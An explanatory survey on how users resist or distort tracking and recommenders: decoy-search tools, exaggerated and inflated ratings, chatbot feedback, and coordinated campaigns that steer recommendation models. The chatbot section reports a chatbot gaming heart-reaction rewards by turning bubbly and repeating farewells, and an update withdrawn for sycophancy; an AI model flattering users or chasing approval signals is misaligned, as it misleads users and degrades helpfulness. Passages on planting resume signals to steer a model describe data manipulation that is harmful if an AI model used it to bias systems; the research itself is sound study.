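Some people seem to avoid things when they feel watched, including a few TikTok users who said they would watch more embarrassing videos in a private mode. But these users were imagining a feature that didn't exist, so their answers are weak evidence of how much people avoid in practice.

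Now suppose that every user installs a program that sends a decoy search about diabetes in half of all weeks, chosen at random. If the engine doesn't recognize decoys, it will receive a diabetes search in 90 percent of weeks from people with diabetes and in 55 percent from others. One week with a search then raises the estimated probability that a user has diabetes only to 0.15. If the engine recognizes and deletes every decoy, the estimate returns to 0.47. If it recognizes nine decoys out of ten, the estimate is nearly as high, at 0.38.

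Even decoys that nobody can tell from real searches may fail if they arrive at a predictable rate. Over ten weeks, diabetes-related searches will typically appear in nine weeks for a user with diabetes and in five or six for other users. A search engine that knows how the decoy program works and sees such searches in nine weeks will put the probability of diabetes at about two-thirds, without knowing which searches were real. The estimate would stay at its initial 0.10 only if the program sent a decoy for every user every week.

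It is reasonable to assume that the engine's operator knows how the program works. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (Balsa, 2023) evaluates tools against an observer who fully knows their design and tries to undo their effects. If the operator doesn't know about the decoys, though, a healthy user whose program sends one will look 47 percent likely to have diabetes.

Someone who splits their activity might make all their diabetes searches from a second account. The search engine then assigns a 0.02 probability of diabetes to the main account and 0.47 to the second. Both estimates are reasonable given the records, but the higher one isn't attached to the person's name unless the engine links the accounts. *PriveShield* (2025) describes a browser extension that automates this tactic by sorting websites into isolated profiles, each with its own cookies, the small files that trackers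 use to recognize a browser. This stops advertising exchanges from matching cookies across profiles, although trackers have other ways to link visits.

### Decoy searches

TrackMeNot is a free Firefox extension that sends decoy searches in the background. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), who created it, reported more than 350,000 downloads since its release in August 2006. According to *TrackMeNot* (2011), the release followed AOL's disclosure of 650,000 users' searches, and the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantee of privacy.

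Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, describe a later version of the program, which started with a list of searches taken from news feeds and popular queries. It picked one at random, sometimes altered it, and sent it to the search engine. It could also send several related searches in quick succession, as people do, and visit some of the results while avoiding ads. Over time, it replaced items on the list with words from search results, so the decoys moved closer to the user's own topics.

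To test whether a search engine could tell real searches from TrackMeNot's decoys, Peddinti and Saxena took three months of searches by 60 people from the AOL records. They used the first two months to train standard machine-learning classifiers and ran TrackMeNot alongside the last month of searches. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88 percent of the real searches and mistook only 0.02 percent of the decoys for real ones. At those rates, if someone made 100 real searches among 1,000 decoys, the engine would recover about 49 of the real ones with almost no decoys mixed in, which is plenty for a profile. The share of real searches identified ranged from 100 percent for some users to less than 10 percent for others.

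The engine in this test could draw on two months of searches from before each person installed the program. Other researchers found further weaknesses. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) reports that grouping searches by meaning separates some of the real ones from the decoys. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) cites an attack that identified 45.3 percent of TrackMeNot queries and 51.6 percent of queries from GooPIR, another tool for disguising searches, by comparing new searches with what was already known about the user. Houssiau et al., in *Web Privacy*, describe an earlier review in which Balsa and others evaluated search obfuscators and concluded that attackers could defeat every one.

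A company that could filter out decoys may not do so. Degeling and Herrmann (2016), in *Your Interests According to Google*, ran automated browsing sessions based on links that about 500 Reddit users had posted, then checked which interests Google had assigned to each session. Google tracked the sessions on 81 percent of the pages and assigned 17 interests on average. They did not disguise their decoy traffic and found no evidence that Google was filtering it.

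### Clicks on hidden ads

AdNauseam, the browser extension Howe and Nissenbaum describe in their paper *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, applies obfuscation to advertising. It finds the ads on a page, hides them from the user and stores them in a "vault" that the user can look through. It then sends the signals a browser would send if the user had clicked on them. Users can set the probability of a click on each ad anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

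The extension doesn't run any code it receives after clicking an ad, because ads can carry malicious software. But some ad networks count a click only after their code has run in the browser, so they may never count the decoy clicks.

Howe and Nissenbaum also want AdNauseam to work as a protest, which conflicts with concealment because a company has to detect the program to notice the protest. If it does, it can discard all of that user's clicks. The user then escapes profiling based on clicks, but the company's data about everyone else is unaffected. The click setting lets users choose between a visible protest and decoys that are harder to detect.

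The published evaluation mostly measures AdNauseam's performance as an ad blocker. In tests that each used between 15 and 85 popular websites, the browser contacted fewer outside companies and loaded pages faster with AdNauseam than with no blocker or with Adblock Plus. uBlock Origin, the blocker on which AdNauseam is based, did better still. Howe and Nissenbaum left to future work the questions of whether ad networks register the decoy clicks and whether the clicks change users' profiles.

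They distributed about 50,000 copies in six months, mostly through Google's Chrome store. In January 2017 they learned that Google had banned the extension. Google's stated reason was that an extension must have a single clear purpose.

### Fake page visits chosen by a learned policy

HARPO chooses decoys for their effect on a user's profile, which TrackMeNot and AdNauseam don't check. Zhang, Psounis and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards (*Harpo*, 2022). HARPO picks the topic of each fake visit from 193 categories, based on the pages the browser has visited so far. Training rewarded it for distorting the tracker's estimate and also encouraged it to vary its choices. Real trackers reveal little about their methods, so the researchers trained HARPO against models that imitated the trackers.

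The researchers then tested it on real trackers with 100 simulated users, who each made 100 page visits, about one in ten of them a decoy. Two days later, they looked up the interests the data broker Oracle had assigned to each user. They also recorded how much ten bidders offered to show each user an ad. A high bid suggests that the bidder thinks the ad matches the user's interests, so the researchers treated a rise in bids as a sign of a distorted profile. One of the methods they compared was based on TrackThis, a Mozilla tool that opens a preset list of pages.

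| Source of fake visits | Share of assigned interests that were false | Interests added or removed | Average bid per thousand ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | $0.29 |
| Ad pages, adapted from AdNauseam | 13% | 1.5 | $0.35 |
| Preset pages, adapted from TrackThis | 33% | 2.8 | $0.26 |
| Random topics | 33% | 3.2 | $0.49 |
| Random topics, favoring those with a large average effect | 31% | 3.2 | $0.60 |
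| HARPO | 43% | 5.2 | $1.82 |

HARPO clearly distorted profiles the most, and did similarly well with browsing histories from the AOL records. But it added an average of 3.9 false interests and removed only 1.3 true ones, so more than half of the interests in a typical distorted profile were still correct. For the AdNauseam row, Zhang and colleagues visited randomly chosen ad pages at a fixed rate instead of clicking the ads on each page, so they did not test the actual extension.

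To measure detectability, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish browsing histories with fake visits from those without. More fake visits distorted profiles more but were easier to detect. At any level of distortion, HARPO was harder to detect than the other methods. However, the classifier used only page content, and a tracker could also notice that HARPO opens its pages in background tabs. The researchers also assumed that the tracker had no undistorted history of the user, the kind of record that made TrackMeNot's decoys easy to filter.

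HARPO can also preserve chosen interests. When the researchers set it to preserve five of 20 interests, the average number of changes among those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and the other interests were distorted no less than before. Someone could therefore keep getting ads about cycling while hiding an interest in debt advice.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, lists HARPO among the defenses against behavioral profiling. It also describes tools that add noise to the technical details trackers use to recognize a browser. It reports that comparative evaluations have consistently found detectable traces of such defenses.

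### Keeping the service useful

Balsa distinguishes obfuscation by its effect on the service. Let *r* be a person's real activity and *q* the activity that the service sees. Let *l* measure the loss of privacy and *u* the usefulness of the service. Both kinds of obfuscation aim to reduce the loss of privacy, so *l*(*q*) ≤ *l*(*r*), but they differ in usefulness:

> utility-preserving: *u*(*q*) = *u*(*r*)
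>
> utility-degrading: *u*(*q*) < *u*(*r*)

If a video site doesn't personalize its results, a program can add decoy searches without making the site any less useful. The program discards the decoys' results, and the user's real searches return the same results as before.

If a site personalizes results from each user's history, decoys in that history will spoil the results. Balsa's solution is to put the decoys in dummy accounts and keep the real account clean. The site still personalizes the real account correctly but can't tell which account belongs to a real person. But the site can still target the user through the real account.

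Dummy accounts are no longer harmless when a site uses collaborative filtering, because their false histories also affect other people's recommendations and eventually the user's own. To avoid this, the site would have to maintain a separate version of its collective recommendations for every dummy account, which Balsa calls "ridiculously expensive". More generally, people can't help improve a service for others without revealing something about themselves. People who only want to use the service themselves could in principle keep everything private, but the technology may be too expensive.

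### People often hide the wrong things

Without a program to choose for them, people have to work out which information reveals what they want to hide. Hagenbach and Salas tested this with 970 Americans, who answered six questions about themselves, such as whether they had children and which ice cream flavor they preferred. In each of four rounds, participants tried to stop an algorithm from guessing one of their answers. They could hide any of the six answers for £0.20 each, but could not lie. They lost up to £2, depending on the probability the algorithm assigned to the true answer. The algorithm had learned from the answers of about 500 other people and inferred nothing from an answer being hidden.

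The best choice was always to hide the answer in question, and sometimes to hide one other answer too. A married parent who wants to conceal their marital status should also hide that they have children, because most parents in the data were married. An unmarried parent with the same aim should reveal that they have children, because this leads the algorithm to wrongly predict that they are married.

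Participants made the best choice in only 34 percent of rounds, and in a fifth of rounds they didn't even hide the answer the algorithm was trying to guess. Half of them read an explanation that the algorithm had learned correlations from other people's answers. Those who read it made the best choice in 31 percent of rounds, compared with 37 percent for those who didn't.

The explanation did the most harm when the question was about a participant's favorite ice cream. No other answer helped predict it, but people who had read about correlations looked for one and paid to hide irrelevant answers. The share making the best choice fell from 50 to 37 percent. When the question was about nuclear power, the explanation led more people to hide their gender, which did help predict their answer. This helped people with typical views for their gender and hurt those with unusual views, who would have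 done better to reveal their gender. Knowing how an algorithm works was therefore of little use to people who didn't know the patterns in its data or how typical they were themselves.

*Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference* (2023) reports that people are similarly weak at hiding information by altering data. Participants tried to change a text to hide its author's gender, a set of photos to hide the country, and a social network to hide a missing link. Algorithms designed for these tasks did better, and people were less likely to make the changes that mattered most.

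### The ethics of false data

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend obfuscation, but they ask anyone who builds such a tool whether its aims are laudable and whether another method could achieve them with fewer drawbacks. Howe and Nissenbaum apply these questions to AdNauseam. They argue that its aim is defensible because advertisers' surveillance is secretive and goes against most users' wishes. They also regard privacy as a collective good, like clean air, and argue that an ad blocker protects privacy only for the people who install it.

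They admit that they can't fully compare the costs, but argue that people can hardly avoid tracking without giving up the web and that regulators had made little progress. This argument is less convincing for someone who wants only personal protection, since uBlock Origin provided more of it in their own tests, without false clicks. The case for clicking depends on the value of the protest and of making the collected data less reliable.

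Critics object that advertisers pay for the false clicks, and some call this click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that fraudsters click to make money, while AdNauseam's users do not. This is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but advertisers pay the same whatever the motive, and some of the money may go to the companies that do the tracking. HARPO avoids this problem because it doesn't click on ads. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HARPO could still make advertising less effective and reduce websites' income, but they argue that blocking ads costs websites more.

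Another objection is that obfuscation pollutes data. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that this is its purpose, because they consider the profiling illegitimate. Their reply is stronger for advertising profiles than for recommenders, where false activity can also worsen recommendations for people who never agreed to join a protest.

Critics also accuse users of free riding on websites that other people support by letting themselves be tracked. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that this criticism assumes trackers are entitled to the data, and that ads can pay for content without tracking anyone. By default, AdNauseam leaves ads alone on sites that commit to respecting "Do Not Track" requests. This exemption could help few websites, because "Do Not Track" had not been widely adopted and some advertisers rejected it, as Degeling and Herrmann noted in 2016.

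## Inflated and exaggerated ratings

People who rate something usually know that their score will have consequences, so a star rating may not reflect their actual opinion. Some exaggerate to pull an average toward their own view. Others are generous because a low score would hurt someone or get them into trouble.

### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose nine people have rated a restaurant, and their scores average 8 out of 10. A tenth person thinks it deserves a 7. An honest 7 would bring the average to 7.9, while a 1 would bring it to 7.3. If this person wants the published average to be as close to 7 as possible, the 1 works better, since it would take a score of −2 to bring the average down to exactly 7.

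Suppose five people think a restaurant deserves 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and each can revise their score to pull the average toward their own opinion. They reach an equilibrium when the two harshest give it a 1 and the other three give it a 10, for an average of 6.4. The honest average would have been 7, so someone who reads only the average is not badly misled. A recommender that learns from individual scores loses much more information, because it cannot distinguish the person who thinks the restaurant is a 7 from the one who thinks it is a 9.

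Publishing the median, or middle score, would remove the incentive to exaggerate in this group. The median of the honest ratings is 7, and the person who favors a 5 can't lower it by giving a 1. But when most people give the top score, nearly everything has the same median, so it is of little use.

Exaggerating a rating has less effect as ratings accumulate. After 999 ratings that average 8, a rating of 1 lowers the average by 0.007 and a rating of 7 lowers it by 0.001. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) notes that on Airbnb, the home rental site, averaging and rounding reduce the effect of any single rating.

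There is little evidence of how often people exaggerate for this reason. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines an online labor market where 0.9 percent of recent scores were at the bottom of the scale and 0.1 percent were one step higher. Exaggeration could produce this cluster at the bottom, but so could employers who were unhappy with everything about the work. About 83 percent of scores were in the top quarter-star.

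### Rising scores in a labor market

Employers on an online labor market hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry, then score them from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job. The platform combines the six scores into one rating. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in four other marketplaces.

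Scores may have risen because workers improved. To check, the researchers trained a model to predict scores from employers' written comments in an early period, then applied it to later comments. Between early 2006 and early 2016, actual scores rose by 0.90 stars and predicted scores by only 0.29. By this measure, lower standards account for about two-thirds of the increase. The estimate depends on the method. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the work, put the share at at least 35 to 45 percent. Scores also rose among employers who called the work "terrible", from an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

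The platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave at least four stars. Almost nobody criticized in public a worker they had praised in private.

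In March 2015, the platform announced that it would use the private scores, which by then ran from 0 to 10, to calculate an average for each worker's public profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers couldn't tell who had given which score. The private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. The gap between actual scores and those predicted from comments grew by an average of 0.13 points, or about 8 percent of a standard deviation. This is a small change, but the gap was still widening month by month.

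Because workers couldn't identify who had rated them, Filippas and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to employers' reluctance to harm workers' prospects. They acknowledge that workers may also have started telling employers how much the private score mattered. The change applied to everyone at once, so the researchers had no control group.

### When high scores become normal

Filippas and colleagues argue that rating inflation reinforces itself. In early 2007, a four-star rating was above average, but by 2016 it was far below average and made a worker look bad. Employers who didn't want to hurt a worker therefore had to give five stars, which pushed the average up further.

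Their mathematical model supports only part of this argument. It has just two ratings, good and bad. An employer who receives bad work gives it a good rating anyway if

> *b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

Here *b* is how much the employer values telling the truth, Δ*w* is the pay the worker would lose because of a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss that the employer feels. Suppose half of workers do good work 80 percent of the time and the rest do so 20 percent of the time. Good work is worth 1, and workers earn what employers expect their work to be worth. If all employers are honest, a bad rating costs a worker 0.36. If nearly all of them hide bad work, it costs only 0.18, because employers can then infer little from a good rating.

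In this model, a bad rating becomes less harmful as dishonesty spreads, which slows inflation. If *b* is 0.1 and employers' values of *c* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 43 percent of employers remain honest in equilibrium. The argument that inflation reinforces itself applies only to scales with intermediate scores, such as four stars, that can shift from respectable to damaging.

### Retaliation on eBay

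Raters may also fear retaliation. Until 2007, the auction site eBay relied on ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other. Each rating appeared as soon as it was submitted, so whoever rated second could respond in kind. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70 percent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 percent of transactions, but both did in 64 percent. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

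Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2 percent of mutual ratings, though the threat of it can keep unhappy buyers quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of transactions, but in their samples from the US and German sites, fewer than 2 percent of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn.

The researchers compared two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. Over 60 rounds, buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose its quality after the sale. Buyers had no way to cheat, so a negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation. One group used open ratings like eBay's. Another used simultaneous ratings, where neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. A third used open ratings plus a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't see before responding.

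| Result | Open ratings | Simultaneous ratings | Open plus detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open ratings | – | 16%, not significant | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative, but simultaneous ratings reduced participation. eBay chose the detailed ratings, which it introduced in 2007, and showed sellers only the averages. Some buyers used them to make complaints they would not make openly. About 15 percent of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1 out of 5 still gave the seller a positive open rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4 percent of these buyers, compared with 47 percent of those who complained openly.

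Making complaints safer may also improve how sellers behave. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change to eBay's feedback system that made it less risky for buyers to report a bad experience. Buyers became more satisfied, but sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate, which suggests that the existing sellers made more effort.

### Simultaneous reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested simultaneous reviews in a field experiment on trips that ended in May and June 2014. In the control group, a review appeared as soon as the guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, reviews stayed hidden until both the guest and host had submitted one or the review period ended.

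The effect on ratings was small. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that five-star reviews fell from 74 to 73 percent of guests' reviews, and reviews with negative text rose from 13 to 14 percent. Retaliation fell more clearly. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests gave 31 percent fewer one-star ratings when they couldn't see the host's review first.

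Participation rose by about 2 percent among guests and 10 percent among hosts, whereas it had fallen in the eBay laboratory study. Fradkin and colleagues think people were curious to see what the other side had written. Anonymous students trading for small sums may not have been as curious. The more candid reviews did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings win bookings because guests can't recognize them.

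Revealing both sides' reviews at the same time stops people from answering one review with another, but it doesn't make them less reluctant to harm a host or worker. The labor market that Filippas and colleagues studied revealed ratings this way, and its scores still rose. Some high ratings may also be deserved. In *You get what you give*, Proserpio, Xu and Zervas (2018) model hosts and guests who try harder when the other side does, which would produce good stays as well as good reviews.

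### Private ratings, specific scales and silence

Private ratings are more candid, but the labor market's experience suggests that they may stay candid only while they have no effect on the person rated. If a platform quietly used them to decide which workers to show first, employers would become less candid once they found out. Filippas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making ratings matter and keeping them informative.

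More specific scales let people make distinctions without being unkind. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) ran a randomized trial in a large online labor market with scales made up mostly of favorable phrases, so that an employer could politely choose a description below the best one. The new scales reduced inflation and made ratings substantially more informative, but the gain may not last. Filippas and colleagues expect changes such as a higher top score or extra categories to help only temporarily, because people can inflate the new scale too.

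A quota on high ratings would prevent inflation. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers rate no more than half of their subordinates "most qualified". But a quota is hard to apply to a customer who rates one driver at a time. Holtz and Fradkin instead suggest displaying each rating relative to other users' ratings, which would show newcomers that 4.7 stars can be a poor score.

Platforms can also treat a missing rating as information. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first gets 60 positive ratings and one negative, and the second gets 90 positive and two negative. The first looks slightly better if the platform counts only the ratings left, with 98.4 percent positive against 97.8, but the second is far ahead if it counts positive ratings as a share of all sales, with 90 percent against 60.

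An Airbnb experiment supports the idea that silent customers are less satisfied on average. Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon to review listings that had no reviews. The offer raised the number of reviews by 53 percent (Fradkin and Holtz) and lowered the share with five stars by eight percentage points (Holtz and Fradkin). Even so, most silent guests had no complaint, and the extra reviews did not increase the nights sold or improve the quality of later stays. If customers learned that silence hurt a seller, the kinder ones would start leaving positive ratings to avoid hurting the seller.

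A platform may not want to end rating inflation altogether. In *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, Decker reports that more than 71 percent of US Airbnb listings displayed five stars in 2019 and argues that grouping so many listings at the top can raise the platform's profits.

### Ratings for oneself and ratings for others

People have different incentives when they rate things to train their own recommendations. A viewer who gives a film one star on a streaming service doesn't hurt anyone they have met, so Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in film ratings. The viewer also has no reason to try to move the film's average if the service uses the score only to choose their next film. They may still misstate their opinion to get recommendations they will enjoy, like the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated.

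When a single score both rewards a worker and guides the platform's recommendations, an employer who gives five stars to a mediocre programmer out of kindness may also teach the platform to recommend similar programmers. Asking a separate question for each purpose would help, as would making ratings affect the employers who give them. *Boomerang* (2019) proposes the second approach for online labor markets. If a high score made an employer more likely to get the same worker again, an employer who was unhappy with the work would have a reason not to give one.

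### Thumbs-up for chatbots

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't get anyone fired. It also has little effect on the answers the user gets later, because the company may use it to train a model for millions of people. Recent studies still find that these ratings are biased, but they do not show that users are deliberately steering the model.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions users can add to its messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get one, counting every message without a heart as a negative example, and then rewarded the chatbot for messages that scored well. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving this reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by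 9.7 percent, and tripling the weight raised it by 28 percent.

The chatbot also became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often give hearts to close a conversation warmly, so when hearts carried too much weight, the chatbot began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users also tend not to reward even appropriate refusals, so the prediction model sometimes penalized them.

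*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar biases in thumbs-up data from chatbots in public use. Users often skipped the button when a chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it when it gave the final answer, so a model trained on their clicks favored long answers over questions. The developers decided not to train directly on these signals and used them only as an extra score when ranking possible answers.

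After withdrawing an overly agreeable ChatGPT update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might reduce the influence of a pleasant farewell, but satisfaction over weeks is harder to attribute to any one answer.

Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next, such as a correction or a complaint. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a more cautious system that first uses a language model to check whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the assistant's effort don't count. This avoids mistaking politeness for approval, but it leaves the system with less to learn from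 and misses users who give up without saying anything.

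## Groups of users who steer a recommender together

One user's rating hardly changes what a large recommender shows to other people. Groups have more influence, partly because recommenders show only the items that rank above a cutoff. If a feed shows the ten items with the highest scores, an item that climbs from 500th place to 11th still doesn't appear, while one that climbs from 11th to 10th does. A single "like" seldom moves an item into the top ten, but several hundred might.

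In the Prolific survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 of 100 respondents had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had interacted, 16 of them to promote sources they liked or morally supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman who was raising money and had asked for help reaching more feeds. Twenty had avoided interacting, most often to keep from spreading harmful or political content. These were mostly individual acts, so the survey doesn't show how many people join organized campaigns, such as the ones users have organized to boost Black creators on TikTok and books by marginalized authors.

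### Algorithmic collective action

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, gave such campaigns a general model. In *algorithmic collective action*, users of a platform change their own data according to a shared plan in order to steer the platform's learning algorithm. A fraction α of users joins the group, which pools its members' data and tells each of them what to change. The company then trains its algorithm on a mixture:

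> training data = α × (members' changed data) + (1 − α) × (everyone else's data)

The group's success is how often the trained algorithm does what the group wants. In experiments with freelancers, members planted a signal in their resumes so that a language model would assign any resume containing it to a chosen job category. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, success grows rapidly with the share of workers who take part. Hardt and colleagues conclude that even a very small share can exert significant control over the algorithm.

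A small group can succeed if few other people's data contradict it. Suppose 50 of 10,000 freelancers add a rare symbol to their resumes, and only five others use it. The group is 0.5 percent of the users but supplies 50 of the 55 examples the model can use to learn what the symbol means. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups.

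The resume writers put the signal in the same documents they want the model to classify. Users who want to change strangers' feeds have a harder task, because they can't alter the strangers' data.

### How a niche taste disappears and comes back

In the music example, folk fans had to show the service which group they belonged to. Fedorova and colleagues study whether mainstream users can help such a minority by inflating their ratings of its favorites.

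Their recommender works from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns of taste and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The recommender keeps only the patterns stronger than a cutoff, which represents the limit on how much it can learn.

Suppose 218 readers each like one of four books:

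| Readers | Thriller | Romance | Poetry | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thriller fans | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 romance fans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 poetry fans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 chess fans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a block matrix, in which the mainstream and niche readers have no tastes in common. Each set of fans forms its own pattern. The strength of a pattern is the square root of the number of fans, so the strengths are 10, 10, 3 and 3. With a cutoff of 5, the recommender drops both niche patterns. The rows for the poetry and chess fans then contain only zeros, so the recommender gives them one of the most popular books, a thriller or a romance.

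Now half of the thriller fans and half of the romance fans decide to help the poetry fans. All 100 give the poetry book the same rating, although their true rating is 0.

| Participants' rating of the poetry book | Strength of the weaker pattern containing poetry | Poetry fans get | Participants get | Readers who get a book they like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Thriller or romance | Their favorite | 200 |
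| 0.5 | 4.3 | Thriller or romance | Their favorite | 200 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | Poetry | Their favorite | 209 |
| 1.2 | 6.1 | Poetry | Poetry | 109 |

A rating of 0.5 is too low to help. The participants also like popular books, so part of the weight they add merges into the mainstream patterns and doesn't make poetry stand out. They need a rating above about 0.69 to pass the cutoff. If only one of them rated the book 0.8, the strength would rise only from 3.0 to 3.1.

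A rating of 1.2 is too high because it exceeds what the participants give their own favorites, so the recommender treats them as poetry fans and shows them a book they don't want. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this in their general result by keeping the inflated rating below the lowest rating any mainstream user gives a favorite. The chess fans gain nothing in any of these cases because the campaign helps only the book its participants chose.

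The researchers also provide a procedure for finding a rating that works, and prove that the procedure tolerates small errors in its inputs. But those inputs include the recommender's cutoff and summary figures about everyone's tastes, which a real group would have to guess. The group also has to persuade people to take part, even though each participant puts effort into a book they don't care about and the campaign would probably succeed without any one of them. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects algorithmic campaigns to this old problem of free riding, most associated with the economist Mancur Olson.

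### A protest that benefits the platform

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a successful campaign of this kind can benefit the platform, even though participants often see themselves as resisting it. If the platform wants accurate recommendations, it gains in the example because 209 readers get a book they like instead of 200. If it wants engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, it gains much more, because the participants add 100 ratings of 0.8 and raise the total from 218 to 298.

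The engagement result follows almost directly from the definition, since any inflated rating counts as more engagement. A failed campaign with ratings of 0.5 would still add 50 to the total without helping any reader. The accuracy result is more informative, but it rests on the assumption that the platform wants niche readers to find niche books. A platform that had suppressed the content on purpose would not welcome the campaign, and the researchers acknowledge that some platforms' aims could suffer.

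### The Goodreads experiment

To test the idea with messier tastes, the researchers used records from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on data from 85,238 users. The model received up to 25 of a user's earlier interactions with young-adult books and had to pick which two of four books published in 2015 the user had shelved.

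The researchers then simulated a campaign for ten books by ten little-known authors. The collective was a random 80 percent of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the ten targets. The researchers replaced one of each participant's shelved 2015 books with a target book and added invented four-star ratings for older books by one, three or seven of the target authors.

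The test used other users who really had shelved a target book, and offered the models books by the 100 most popular authors as alternatives. Across all ten authors, the original model picked the target book in 47 of 149 cases. After the campaign with one added rating per participant, the model picked it in 145. Adding more ratings didn't help, as the model picked it in 145 cases with three added ratings and 142 with seven.

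These gains are large, but the test included only people who liked the target books, so it can't show whether the model learned who wants them or now recommends them to almost anyone. Accuracy also fell somewhat more than the paper suggests. It reports that the share of at least partly correct answers fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but random guessing would get at least one of the two books right five times out of six. The share of fully correct answers fell from 66.9 percent to between 64.0 and 65.1 percent. The researchers expect smaller collectives to work too, but they tested only the 80 percent.

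### Sixty playlists

Much smaller groups succeeded in a simulation in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). In it, fans each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they already have. The recommender learns from playlists which songs tend to follow which, then suggests songs to continue other people's playlists. The researchers used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists.

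The song's position in a playlist greatly affects how often the model recommends it. In one strategy, each fan places it directly after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear only once, so the model has little other evidence about what should follow them, and a single placement can determine what it recommends next. The researchers measured *amplification*, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed.

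| Share of playlists changed | After the rarest song | Random position | Same position in every playlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | almost 0 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | less than 0.1 |

As few as 60 playlists could have a large effect. Amplification peaked at about 25, with 0.025 percent of playlists, which gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song equally common in the training data. The exposure is still modest in absolute terms, since an amplification of 22.8 with 0.02 percent of playlists means the model recommends the song for about one playlist in 220.

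Larger groups did better by placing the song just before a popular one. This concentrates their effort on similar stretches of music, where a small group would be outnumbered. With 2 percent of playlists, they achieved an amplification of about 10.

Fans also have to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from Spotify's public stream counts from 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1 percent of playlists still achieved more than 85 percent of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1 percent achieved about half.

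The campaign did little damage to other recommendations. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to popular, no other song lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained, and participants' own recommendations were as good as before. However, the simulation did not include listeners' reactions or a platform that notices the campaign and responds.

### When two groups act at once

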